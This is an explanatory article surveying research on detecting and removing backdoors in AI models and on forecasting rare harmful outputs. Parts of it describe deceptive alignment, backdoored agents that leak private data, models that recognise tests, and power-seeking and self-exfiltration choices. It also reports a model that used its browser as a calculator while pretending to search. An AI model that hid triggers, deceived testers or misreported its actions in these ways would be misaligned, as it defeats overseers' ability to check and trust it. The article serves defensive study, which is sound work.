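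4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives f with a new random input, or f* with x*. The defender sees the function's full description, can run it on more random inputs, and must accept or reject.

The defender's confidence is the probability of answering correctly against the best attacker. Guessing achieves one half.

Without the random draw in the second step, no defence could work even for very simple functions. Suppose every function in the class labels exactly one input 1 and all others 0, and all inputs are equally likely. If the attacker saw x* before choosing f, they could choose the f that labels x* as 1 and an f* that labels some other random input as 1, in effect removing a backdoor from f instead of adding one. These functions disagree on only two inputs. Whether given f or f*, the defender receives a function with its 1 in a random place and an unrelated random input,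 so they could not tell the two cases apart even with unlimited computing power.

The same class is easy to defend when the steps are in the right order. The attacker must commit to f before the random trigger is drawn, so f almost certainly labels the trigger 0, and the backdoored function f* must label it 1. A defender who rejects whenever the function labels the given input 1 will almost always be right, because a clean function would rarely label a random input 1.

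Real attackers choose their own triggers. A theorem about random triggers still applies to an attacker whose method would work equally well for any trigger, but not to one who designs the clean model and the trigger to fit each other. Christiano and colleagues see this as the main flaw in using the game to model deceptive alignment, where the trigger results from the architecture and training data rather than a random draw.

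### How flexibility limits the defender

How well an unlimited defender can do depends almost entirely on how flexible the class of functions is. The standard measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Functions that output 1 on exactly one input have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them can label two inputs 1. Straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3, because they can split some sets of three points in all eight ways, but no set of four points in all sixteen.

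For a class with VC dimension d, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(d × ε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The proof supplies the constants. Some defence achieves at least 1 − 15dε, and some attacker holds every defence to at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, except that guessing always gives one half.

| VC dimension | Largest share of inputs changed | Confidence some defence guarantees | Most that any defence can guarantee |
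|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 1 billion | 1 in a million | 50% | 50% |
| 1 billion | 1 in a trillion | 98.5% | 99.95% |

The defender does better as the backdoor gets rarer, whereas in random testing a rarer trigger is harder to find. Here the defender already has the input, so a small ε only restricts the attacker, who must leave the function unchanged on almost all other inputs.

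The upper limit comes from classes so flexible that the label of one input gives no information about the label of another. An attacker who flips one label of such a function gets another ordinary member of the class. Large neural networks are very flexible, and for common designs the VC dimension is at least roughly the number of parameters. If the VC dimension were 100 billion, the theorem would guarantee 99% confidence only for backdoors that change the labels of fewer than about 7 inputs in 10¹⁵.

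The defence behind the lower limit works by learning and voting. With d = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, the defender draws about 200,000 random inputs, labels them with the function under suspicion, learns a new function from them and uses it to predict the label of the given input. The batch has at most a one-in-five chance of containing any input whose label the attacker changed, so the new function is usually learned only from clean labels. The defender repeats this with thousands of fresh batches and rejects the input if most predictions differ from the suspect function's label.

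Even 98.5% confidence would be hard to use in practice. In this example, the proof bounds the false-alarm rate at 1%, which would allow up to 10 million false alarms a day on a billion daily requests. The game also gives the trigger a 50% chance of appearing, so the 98.5% is not the probability that a flagged request is dangerous. If only one in a billion real requests contains the trigger, nearly every alarm could be false.

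Christiano and colleagues add that this defence may not work against deceptive alignment. It assumes that learning from examples gives a clean function, but if ordinary training produced the deceptive model, training again on similar examples might produce another one.

### What a defender can compute

The learning method in that proof takes exponential time, so no real defender could run it on a large problem. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask what an efficient defender can do. A class of functions is efficiently learnable if some fast algorithm can take a reasonable number of labelled examples and, with high probability, return a function that is almost always right. They show that every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the fast algorithm in the vote. They also prove that an artificial class of random-looking functions is efficiently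 defendable but not efficiently learnable, and leave open whether a natural class with this property exists.

Their negative result concerns Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which are networks of logic gates that can carry out any efficient computation, including a neural network's. If one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation both exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing on these circuits, even if the attacker changes the function on only one of the 2ⁿ possible inputs, where n is the input's length in bits.

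By contrast, if n = 100 and the VC dimension is a billion, the formula for an unlimited defender gives 15dε ≈ 10⁻²⁰ for the same backdoor, so that defender would almost never be wrong. The function's description contains enough information to recognise the trigger, but an efficient defender cannot extract it.

This theorem rules out a general efficient method for per-input claims about such circuits. It also rules out one for absence claims, since a defender who can't distinguish the two cases when given the input can't do so without it. But it is a worst-case result, and the clean function in its proof is also obfuscated. An auditor could respond by refusing to certify any model with parts that nobody can read, though at present that would exclude practically every large neural network.

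None of these theorems implies that gradient descent produces obfuscated mechanisms. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the kind of obfuscation in their proof. They find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in a looser sense, and point out that reverse engineering trained networks is still an active area of research. An auditor with weak tools could miss a mechanism even if it has no cryptographic protection.

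### Reading how the answer came about

A defender can sometimes recognise a trigger from the way the function processes it, without learning from examples. Christiano and colleagues show this for decision trees, which label an input by following a path of yes-or-no questions to a leaf. Their defence counts the distinct questions on the input's path and rejects the input if there are too many. This takes about as long as evaluating the tree once.

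Suppose each tree has at most 1,000 leaves, all inputs are equally likely, and the attacker changes fewer than one input in 10¹⁰. The defender rejects any input whose path includes 17 or more distinct questions. A leaf that deep receives at most 1 in 2¹⁷ inputs, so all the deep leaves together receive less than 1%. A random input to a clean tree therefore rarely causes a false alarm.

If the trigger took at most 16 questions to reach a leaf in both the clean tree and the backdoored one, every input with the same answers to those questions, at most 32 in total, would reach the same two leaves. The two trees would then disagree on all of these inputs, which make up at least 1 in 2³² of all inputs, or about 2 in 10¹⁰. That is more than the attacker may change, so the trigger must take more than 16 questions in at least one tree. Because the trigger is random, its path through the clean tree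 is rarely that long, so the long path is nearly always in the backdoored tree, where the defender can see it.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence, and consider such defences more promising against deceptive alignment than those based on learning or voting. A method that could detect how a model infers that it is in training might work even if the trigger had not been chosen at random.

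But individual parts of a mechanism can look ordinary. The same paper includes an example, found by Thomas Read, of two logical formulas that disagree on exactly one input, or about one in 10³⁰ when inputs have 100 bits. The natural way to write the second formula includes a part that almost never switches on, which a defender could notice. Read's version has no such part, and on random inputs, every gate in it receives each possible pattern of incoming values at least one time in eight.

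This is a proven case of common conditions forming a rare combination. An auditor could collect accurate statistics on every gate and find nothing rare. Rewriting the formula in the natural way makes it look suspicious, so Christiano and colleagues suggest rewriting formulas before inspecting them. No comparable rewriting procedure exists for large neural networks.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

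An operator may not need to detect a backdoor if they can make it harmless. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

The basic idea comes from older work on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds numbers (with wraparound, as on a clock) but gives wrong answers for some inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results. An attacker who corrupted the answer for one pair x and y gains little, because the program rarely receives that pair. The user repeats the calculation with new random numbers and takes the most common answer.

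The same approach works for models that predict a number if the true relationship is close to linear. The defender picks random inputs that lie on a straight line with the input of interest, extrapolates the model's answers along that line, repeats this many times, and takes the median. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input features, but the method loses accuracy. With 1,000 features, a final answer accurate to within 1 unit requires a model that is accurate to within 1/20,000 of a unit on most inputs. The paper also extends the method to polynomials and shows how to produce an entire clean model for some simple yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees.

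Here the attacker may choose both the model and the trigger. The security assumption is only that the ground truth the model is supposed to learn has a simple structure. If it does, the operator gets something close to a guarantee for each input, because the final answer is safe whether or not the original model had a backdoor. Nobody knows of a comparable structure for tasks like writing secure code, where the right answer to one request doesn't follow from the answers to other, random requests.

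Goldwasser and colleagues earlier proposed adding random noise to an input and averaging the model's answers. This neutralises backdoors that rely on small changes to the input, but the defender needs to know how large the changes can be. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger change.

### Backdoors that come from training data

The white-box theorems assume an attacker who controls more than the training labels. In practice, many attackers only add altered examples to the training data, and ordinary training then creates the backdoor. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such an attacker can't get cryptographic protection.

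The proof starts by supposing that training on some number of labelled examples teaches the model to recognise the attacker's triggers, including new ones. The training procedure is then an efficient way to learn the trigger rule, so a defender with the same number of labelled examples could run it and obtain the rule as accurately as the attacker's model did. If the rule is too hard for any efficient method to learn, the model can't learn it either, and the attack fails.

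Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker trained each model to give a fixed response to number sequences that satisfied a secret rule, and the defender trained another copy to recognise the rule from the same number of examples. With an easily learnable rule and 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models were 86–94% accurate on new sequences and the defender's 85–93%. With a rule of a kind used in cryptography, both stayed at about 50%, the chance level. The attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples (82–87% accuracy) but had not learned the rule. For three attacks from earlier research, the attacker's models were 79–90% accurate and the defender's 80–88%.

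These results are evidence that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't install cryptographically hard trigger rules from examples alone. But the theorem assumes the defender has labelled triggers from the start, which an auditor of a suspicious model usually lacks. Kaneko also tested a defender who started without them and used an existing search tool to propose likely triggers. This worked well when the backdoor needed up to eight particular strings to appear together, though it needed more examples, and it mostly failed with ten. The search was also given the exact response that the backdoor would produce, so an auditor looking for an unknown kind of harm would have a much harder job.

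Kaneko stresses that reconstructing a trigger rule differs from detecting a backdoor. The theorem therefore doesn't support absence claims or rate claims. It can help with per-input claims once an incident or a red team has produced enough triggers to learn from. The theorem doesn't cover deceptive alignment, because no labels in the training data define the trigger.

### Watching the mechanism form

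In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Winer, a researcher at ARC, accepts that analysing a finished model's weights would be hopeless in the worst case if someone had obfuscated them. Winer bases a reply to the obfuscation results on the idea that an auditor might do better to watch the model's mechanisms form.

Winer's plan is to monitor training and record each new structure as gradient descent adds it to the weights. A mechanistic estimator of the model's behaviour would use this record as "advice" to calculate a quantity such as the probability of catastrophic failure on a given input distribution, and developers would train the model to make that estimate acceptably small. The advice would also include any fact the model learned, so a harmful plan that depended on a chemical fact unknown to humans would still raise the estimate.

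Christiano and colleagues give some support for the idea. In their proof about circuits, a defender who knew the secret number used to build the original function could easily recognise the trigger, even though it is hidden in the finished circuit. They suggest that access to the whole training process, including the data, might likewise be enough to detect deceptive alignment in a model whose internals nobody can understand.

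If the plan worked, it would support a claim about how often a model fails, possibly even for failures much too rare to sample. Most parts of the research programme are still missing. Winer says that ARC has no good way yet to encode the structures it hopes to record, and does not fully understand a single non-trivial example. Winer also says this part of the agenda contains many "half-baked thoughts". ARC has spent little time on realistic inputs, such as requests people send to a chatbot. A per-input version would have to recognise when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons, and Winer admits to being unable to explain how that would work.

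It is also a conjecture, unproven for neural networks, that observing training reveals mechanisms hidden in the finished weights, and a dishonest developer could make this approach fail. In the white-box results of Goldwasser and colleagues, the attacker runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. An observer who watched every training step would see nothing wrong, so the client would have to supply the random numbers or get proof that they were really random. Deceptive alignment involves no such tampering, which makes it a better target for the plan. But the plan requires access to the training run, which an outside auditor who receives only the finished weights would not have.

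## Forecasting rare behaviour from ordinary tests

A chatbot may refuse two queries in a test even though one would produce harmful instructions once in every thousand attempts and the other never would. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this difference with a query's elicitation probability, the probability that a single output sampled for that query shows the bad behaviour.

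When the bad output is one particular sentence, a tester can calculate this probability without sampling any outputs. The tester feeds the model the query followed by the sentence and multiplies the probabilities the model assigns to the sentence's tokens. For a broader behaviour, such as giving any useful instructions for making a poison, the tester has to sample many outputs and count how many show the behaviour.

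If a model passes all of a hundred tests, the results are identical, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on its failure rate. Elicitation probabilities, which measure how likely each query is to produce the behaviour, nearly all differ across a hundred queries. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, use the largest ones to estimate how fast the risk rises towards the most dangerous queries, and from that they forecast the risk in deployments up to 900 times larger than the test.

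### Extending a line through the worst queries

Their Gumbel-tail method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every query in the test set.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line. One query in n should score above ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a, where a is negative.

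Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives the reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the rescaled maximum of many independent draws follows a distribution from one of three families. One is the Gumbel family, for which ln S becomes almost linear at high scores. There is no proof that language models belong to this family. Jones and colleagues argue for it by analogy with the scaling laws of model training, and then check whether the forecasts work.

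Suppose that in a test of several thousand queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. Then −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which is a reduction of one third for a tenfold increase in queries. A straight line in ψ means that every further tenfold increase reduces −ln p by another third:

| Share of queries at or above this level | −ln p | ψ | p |
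|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 | 1.7% |

If the model then answered 100,000 queries once each, the worst query would have about a 1.7% chance of producing the bad output. The chance of at least one bad output would be about 10%, because many queries ranked just below the worst one add smaller risks. By the same line, a test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would have only about a 0.1% chance of producing a bad output, so the forecast would give a useful warning that an ordinary test almost certainly would not.

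### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fine-tuned to be helpful without refusing, to write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each query, they calculated the probability that a model would answer with one specific harmful sentence. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. They then divided the queries into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000, and used only a test set to forecast the highest of these probabilities in each deployment set.

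For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores in the test set and used its tail to estimate the extreme values. This log-normal baseline is an aggregate view, since it keeps only the mean and standard deviation of the scores. The table gives each method's average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| What they forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
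|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries likely to produce a key word from it | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful sentence in deployment | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of a misaligned choice | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, which is large for a safety decision. But the Gumbel-tail forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, so the remaining forecasts must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Larger test sets reduced the average error from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

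The direction of an error also matters, because an underestimate gives false reassurance. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the highest probability 34% of the time, and the log-normal baseline did so 72% of the time. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, explain why the Gumbel-tail method tends to overestimate. The usual rule for estimating how rare the top few scores are makes them, on average, look less rare than they are, so the fitted line climbs too fast. Even if the tail is perfectly straight, the forecast for a deployment 100 times larger than the test is, on average, the level expected for a deployment 4.6 times larger than that. This bias provides a modest safety margin, but it depends on the shape of the tail.

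The probability of one exact sentence is also a poor measure of harm, because a model can give the same instructions in many different words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku for each query and counted those containing a key word. Their forecasts were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. When some deployment query reached a 50% chance of harm but no test query did, the forecast correctly exceeded 50% three times out of four.

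The misaligned choices in the table concern power-seeking, self-preservation and self-exfiltration (moving the model's weights or important information elsewhere). Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered two-option questions under 100,000 different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives an assistant. In one question, it had to choose between analysing data for a government agency's existing policies and writing new policies itself. On single questions, the Gumbel-tail forecast of the highest probability of a misaligned choice was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline.

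A developer most needs a forecast when no test prompt has made the misaligned answer the more likely one. In those cases the two methods' errors were 0.14 and 0.18, a much smaller advantage, and for scores combined over ten questions the methods were about equally accurate. Jones and colleagues also caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work. These results therefore provide little evidence about a model that seeks power only when it has a real opportunity.

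### Whether the test resembles deployment

All these forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. This held in the experiments because both sets came from one pool. Jones and colleagues suggest that a developer could approximate the deployment distribution with past traffic or a small beta test, but they admit that attackers may adapt their queries to a new model and that users may find new uses for it.

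Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested how well past traffic at OpenAI predicts a new model's misbehaviour. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next response. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurred in these responses and compared the rates with those in real traffic after the newer model's release. Over three releases, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates.

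The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. If the environments had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, caused by changes in what users wrote. For ordinary traffic over a few months, then, assuming a shared distribution seems to reduce accuracy much less than extrapolating does.

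Using real conversations also reduces the risk that a model behaves well because it recognises a test. A detector built on GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the runs in every traditional test suite as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Simulated deployments looked much more like the real conversations, so a deceptively aligned model would have fewer clues that it was being tested. However, an old conversation contains only the opportunities that the earlier model had. If the new model has new tools or more access, the circumstances in which it would defect may never appear.

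Deployment simulation also counts failures without extrapolating from near misses, so it will probably miss failures that are too rare for its sample size, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge.

### Making a rare output common

A tester can also estimate one query's elicitation probability when it is too small to measure by ordinary sampling. Angell and colleagues do this with importance sampling over outputs. They make an unsafe version of the model, collect its outputs, and correct for how much less often the original model would produce them.

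To make the unsafe version, they average the model's activations over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, and take the difference. The result is a direction in activation space closely linked to refusing, and partly removing it while the model runs makes the model refuse less. Here, averaging activations helps produce rare outputs, even though an average couldn't rule them out.

The estimate from k outputs x₁, …, x_k of the unsafe model is

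(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where h is 1 if a judge model calls the output harmful and 0 otherwise, p is the original model's probability of producing that output, and q is the unsafe version's. Suppose 100 out of 500 outputs are harmful, and the original model would produce each of them 2,000 times less often. Each then counts as 1/2,000 of a failure, and the estimate is 100/2,000/500 = 10⁻⁴. If the tester had simply sampled the original model 500 times, there would have been a 95% chance of seeing no harmful output at all.

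The unsafe version must stay fairly close to the original, because otherwise a few outputs with very large weights dominate the sum. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models' token probabilities, or switch to the original after the opening tokens, and choose the settings that should give the steadiest estimates. On harmful requests and on questions that invite flattery or invented facts, the method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

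They made that comparison only for queries where the ordinary samples contained at least one failure. It therefore confirms the method for probabilities down to about 10⁻⁴, but some of their estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹². An estimate that small could easily be wrong if the original model has a way of producing harm that the unsafe version rarely uses. The method also requires access to the model's internals, so an outside auditor with black-box access couldn't use it.

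Angell and colleagues showed why such estimates are needed by asking the same questions repeatedly. They used 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training). In greedy decoding, the model always picks its most probable token.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer under greedy decoding | Requests with at least one in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
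| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge's mistakes could explain part of this increase. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never did anything wrong. The judge was probably more accurate than that, because a constant false-alarm rate above about 1 in 50,000 would have produced more flags for Olmo-3-7B than were observed. But false alarms may be more common on other models' answers. The judge's error rate must be lower than the small probabilities used in the forecast.

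Small changes in wording greatly changed the risk of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had the model Grok-3 rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. For a rewrite that asked for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", it was 0.28, about two million times higher. Ordinary sampling on a subset of 100 requests showed the same pattern. With 100 answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of their riskiest rewrites. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about other wordings of the same request.

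Angell and colleagues then used the 7,725 rewrites to forecast risk on queries they had set aside. If F(τ) is the share of evaluated queries with a risk of at most τ, the probability that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

When 30% of the rewrites were used for evaluation and the other 70% stood in for deployment, the forecasts were close to the actual results. This test is easier than the one in Jones and colleagues' work. The formula uses the observed distribution without extrapolating its tail, so if no evaluated query exceeds τ, then F(τ) = 1 and the forecast is zero for any n. Splitting the rewrites at random also puts versions of nearly every request in both sets.

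Importance sampling can supply the small probabilities that the Gumbel-tail method needs, so the two methods work well together. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes using a different estimation method, GA-AMLS, for the same purpose. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) offers other tools for generating rare outputs and estimating their probability. ARC has also applied importance sampling to inputs.

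### Adding a trigger to the forecast

Extrapolation works when the most dangerous deployment queries are more extreme members of the same population as the test queries. Schwarzer and Niekum separate this into two conditions. The tail has to stay straight out to the size of the deployment, and the test set has to include the kinds of query that will score highest in deployment. A backdoor can break the second condition while the first still holds.

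Suppose the model in the worked example also has a backdoor whose trigger appears in one query in 100 million and makes the bad output almost certain. A test of 1,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of including the trigger. If the test misses it and the backdoor has no effect without its trigger, the ten highest scores are the same as before, and so are the fitted line and every forecast. According to the line, about one query in 10¹⁴ has an elicitation probability above 90%. The real share is one in 100 million, which is a million times higher. A deployment of a billion queries would contain about ten such queries.

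Schwarzer and Niekum describe this case as a mixture in which a rare kind of query makes up a share ε of the distribution. The probability that m test queries include none of the rare kind while N deployment queries include at least one is approximately

e^(−mε) × (1 − e^(−Nε))

In the example, this is more than 99.99%. The forecast is then too low by roughly the gap between the worst rare query and the worst common one. That gap can't be estimated from the common scores, so a better way of drawing the line wouldn't help. Test and deployment queries come from the same distribution here, so the forecast can fail even if people don't change how they use the model.

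The problem also occurs with less extreme mixtures. In one experiment, a language model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were attacks that an algorithm had optimised against the model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one, and the forecasts were typically too low. When the test sets contained only the mildest kind of prompt, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83.

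Forecasts were also wrong on natural prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven models on real user prompts that a public dataset labels as toxic, and the forecast of the highest probability of an offensive first word was too low for all of them. In a separate analysis with 5,000 test prompts and 50,000 deployment prompts, however, the forecast for a similar score was slightly too high on average.

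They propose fine-tuning the model until its worst scores fall near the line, instead of changing the forecasting method. In the password game, this reduced the squared error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. But the training data included the rare attacks, and an auditor looking for an unknown trigger has no examples of it to train on.

A stepwise search also depends on near misses. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate how often prompts from an artificial distribution make a model produce extremely long or repetitive text. They keep the prompts with the longest responses, explore variations of them, keep the longest again, and multiply together the shares kept in each round. If they keep a tenth of the prompts in each of six rounds, the estimate is 10⁻⁶. The method needs only the model's responses, and it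 worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations. Response length suits this search because a fairly long response is a step towards a very long one. A backdoor that reacts only to its complete trigger gives no partial response to select for, so the search would move towards prompts that merely produce long responses.

Real backdoors sometimes fire on ordinary queries too. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes agents with backdoors that send out private data when certain words appear together. With a one-word trigger, the backdoor also fired on 0.8–1.2% of 5,000 ordinary queries. With four or five words, that fell to about 0.1%, while the real triggers still worked more than 94% of the time. A test of 3,000 queries would probably catch a backdoor that misfires once in 1,000, without extrapolation, provided the tester checks where the agent sends data.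 To avoid this, an attacker has to train the backdoor to misfire less often.

A backdoor might also slightly raise the probability of the bad output on every query. This off-trigger trace would move the fitted line. But a harmless model with a somewhat higher ordinary risk could produce the same line, so the auditor would again need a clean copy for comparison.

These methods are therefore good evidence about rare outputs from common queries. Importance sampling measures this rarity directly for each query, and the Gumbel-tail method can extend the results to more queries of the same kind. The estimated rate may be off by an order of magnitude or more, and it holds only for the stated distribution, judge and way of sampling outputs. For rare inputs, the evidence is good only if danger builds up gradually, as it does when some jailbreaks are a little more persuasive than others. The methods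 can also provide evidence about a rare combination of internal conditions if each condition raises the probability of harm a little, because queries that meet some of them will appear among the highest test scores and change the slope of the fitted line. But if the harm requires all the conditions at once, queries that meet only some of them look exactly like safe ones.

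## Estimating rare outputs from sampled activations

An auditor with white-box access can look for near misses inside the model as well as in its outputs. Before a language model picks a token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. If a dangerous token never appears during a test, its logit still shows how far it was from being picked on each input. An auditor could fit a distribution to these logits and estimate how often the model would pick the token.

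Wu and Hilton (2025) tested this idea at ARC in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They compared the approach, which they call activation extrapolation, with methods that search for inputs producing the rare output.

### A test with known answers

Wu and Hilton used small transformers with 1, 2 and 4 layers. The models always chose the token with the highest logit, so only the input was random. They used eight input distributions, including strings of hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code ending in a colon, and random English words. In each distribution, every token is independent of the others.

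For each distribution, they picked 256 target tokens that the model outputs with a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They measured these probabilities by running the model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs. Each method then estimated them with compute limited to about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs.

That many random inputs have about a 6% chance of producing a one-in-a-million output at least once, and a 0.007% chance of producing a one-in-a-billion output. If the target never appears, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its probability of about 1 in 22,000, which is higher than every probability in the test. Ordinary sampling therefore can't tell these targets apart.

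### Searching for inputs

Two of the methods apply importance sampling to inputs instead of outputs. Each success again counts as p/q, where p is now the input's original probability and q is its probability under a distribution that makes the target more common.

Suppose a model outputs a token only when a hexadecimal string ends in four particular characters. The true probability is 1/16⁴, or 1 in 65,536. If q gives each of those characters a probability of one half in its position, one input in 16 produces the token. Each of those inputs is weighted by (1/16)⁴/(1/2)⁴, or 1/4,096. Multiplying the two gives 1/16 × 1/4,096 = 1/65,536, the correct probability, from a few dozen inputs.

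Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) finds such a q with gradients. For each position i and token x, it estimates how much the target's logit would rise if x were in that position. Averaging over inputs gives a score sᵢ(x), and the new probability of the token is proportional to

pᵢ(x) × exp(sᵢ(x)/T)

where a smaller T changes the distribution more strongly. Because this method scores each token separately, it does badly if the target's logit is high only when, say, the last two tokens are the same. No single token raises the logit in that case.

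Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores the whole input instead. It takes a random walk through possible inputs, replacing one token at a time, and spends more time at inputs where the target's logit is high. It uses the gradient to propose replacements, an idea borrowed from a program that searches for jailbreaks. *Optimizing Importance Sampling Methods for Rare Output Estimation in LLMs* (2026) proposes a modified version of this walk.

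Both methods need to find inputs that actually produce the target. If they find none, their estimate is zero.

### Fitting the activations

The simplest activation method, Gaussian Logit Difference, records how far the target's logit is below the highest logit on each input. It fits a bell curve to these gaps and calculates the probability that the gap closes. Suppose the average gap is 20 and the standard deviation is 4. A gap of zero is then five standard deviations from the mean, and the probability of reaching it is about 3 in 10 million. If the standard deviation were 3.6, the estimate would be about 20 times lower. With 65,536 inputs, an auditor can measure the standard deviation to well within 10%, but real gaps don't follow an exact bell curve, and small differences in shape can change the estimate just as much this far from the mean.

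Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) keeps more of the data:

1. Run the model on n random inputs and record the activations just before the step that turns them into logits.
2. Whiten the activations, which means transforming them so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated.
3. Find the shortest vector in the whitened space that would make the model output the target, and take its direction.
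4. Split each activation into a part *a* along that direction and a remainder *b*.
5. Combine every *a* with every *b*, including those from different inputs, and calculate the share of combinations that would produce the target.

From 65,536 activations, this gives 4.3 billion synthetic ones, as many as the real inputs Wu and Hilton needed to measure the true probabilities. For each *b*, the method calculates which values of *a* would make the model output the target and counts how many sampled values qualify, so it doesn't have to check the synthetic activations one by one.

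Suppose the target wins only if *a* is unusually large and *b* falls in a certain region, and each happens on one input in 10,000. If the two are independent, they coincide on one input in 100 million, and the sample has only a 0.07% chance of containing such an input. But the sample should contain six or seven large values of *a* and as many suitable values of *b*. Pairing every sampled *a* with every sampled *b* gives 4.3 billion combinations, of which about 43 succeed, or one in 100 million.

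ARC says QLD works well only if the parts are independent and each contributes about equally to the rare output. If *b* hardly mattered and only one input in 100 million had a large enough *a*, the sample would almost certainly contain no such value, and recombining the parts wouldn't create one.

### The presumption of independence

QLD's last step relies on a principle that Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) describe in general terms in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. If you have estimated the probabilities of A and B but know nothing about how they are related, you multiply the two estimates to get the probability of both, and revise the result if you later notice a connection.

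Their main example is twin primes, pairs of prime numbers that differ by 2. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so the presumption gives a probability of 1/(ln N)² that x and x + 2 are both prime. All known corrections together raise this by only about 30%. But the same reasoning fails for x and x + 1. One of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair of primes, yet the 1/(ln N)² estimate implies with probability 1 that there are infinitely many.

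Christiano, Neyman and Xu conclude that these probabilities measure only the uncertainty due to chance, not the possibility that someone will find a connection. Suppose an auditor bases a safety claim on a calculated failure rate of 10⁻¹², but there is a 1% chance that an unnoticed connection makes the true rate 10⁻⁶. The auditor should then expect a rate of about 10⁻⁸, and lowering the calculated rate would not change that.

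### What the comparison found

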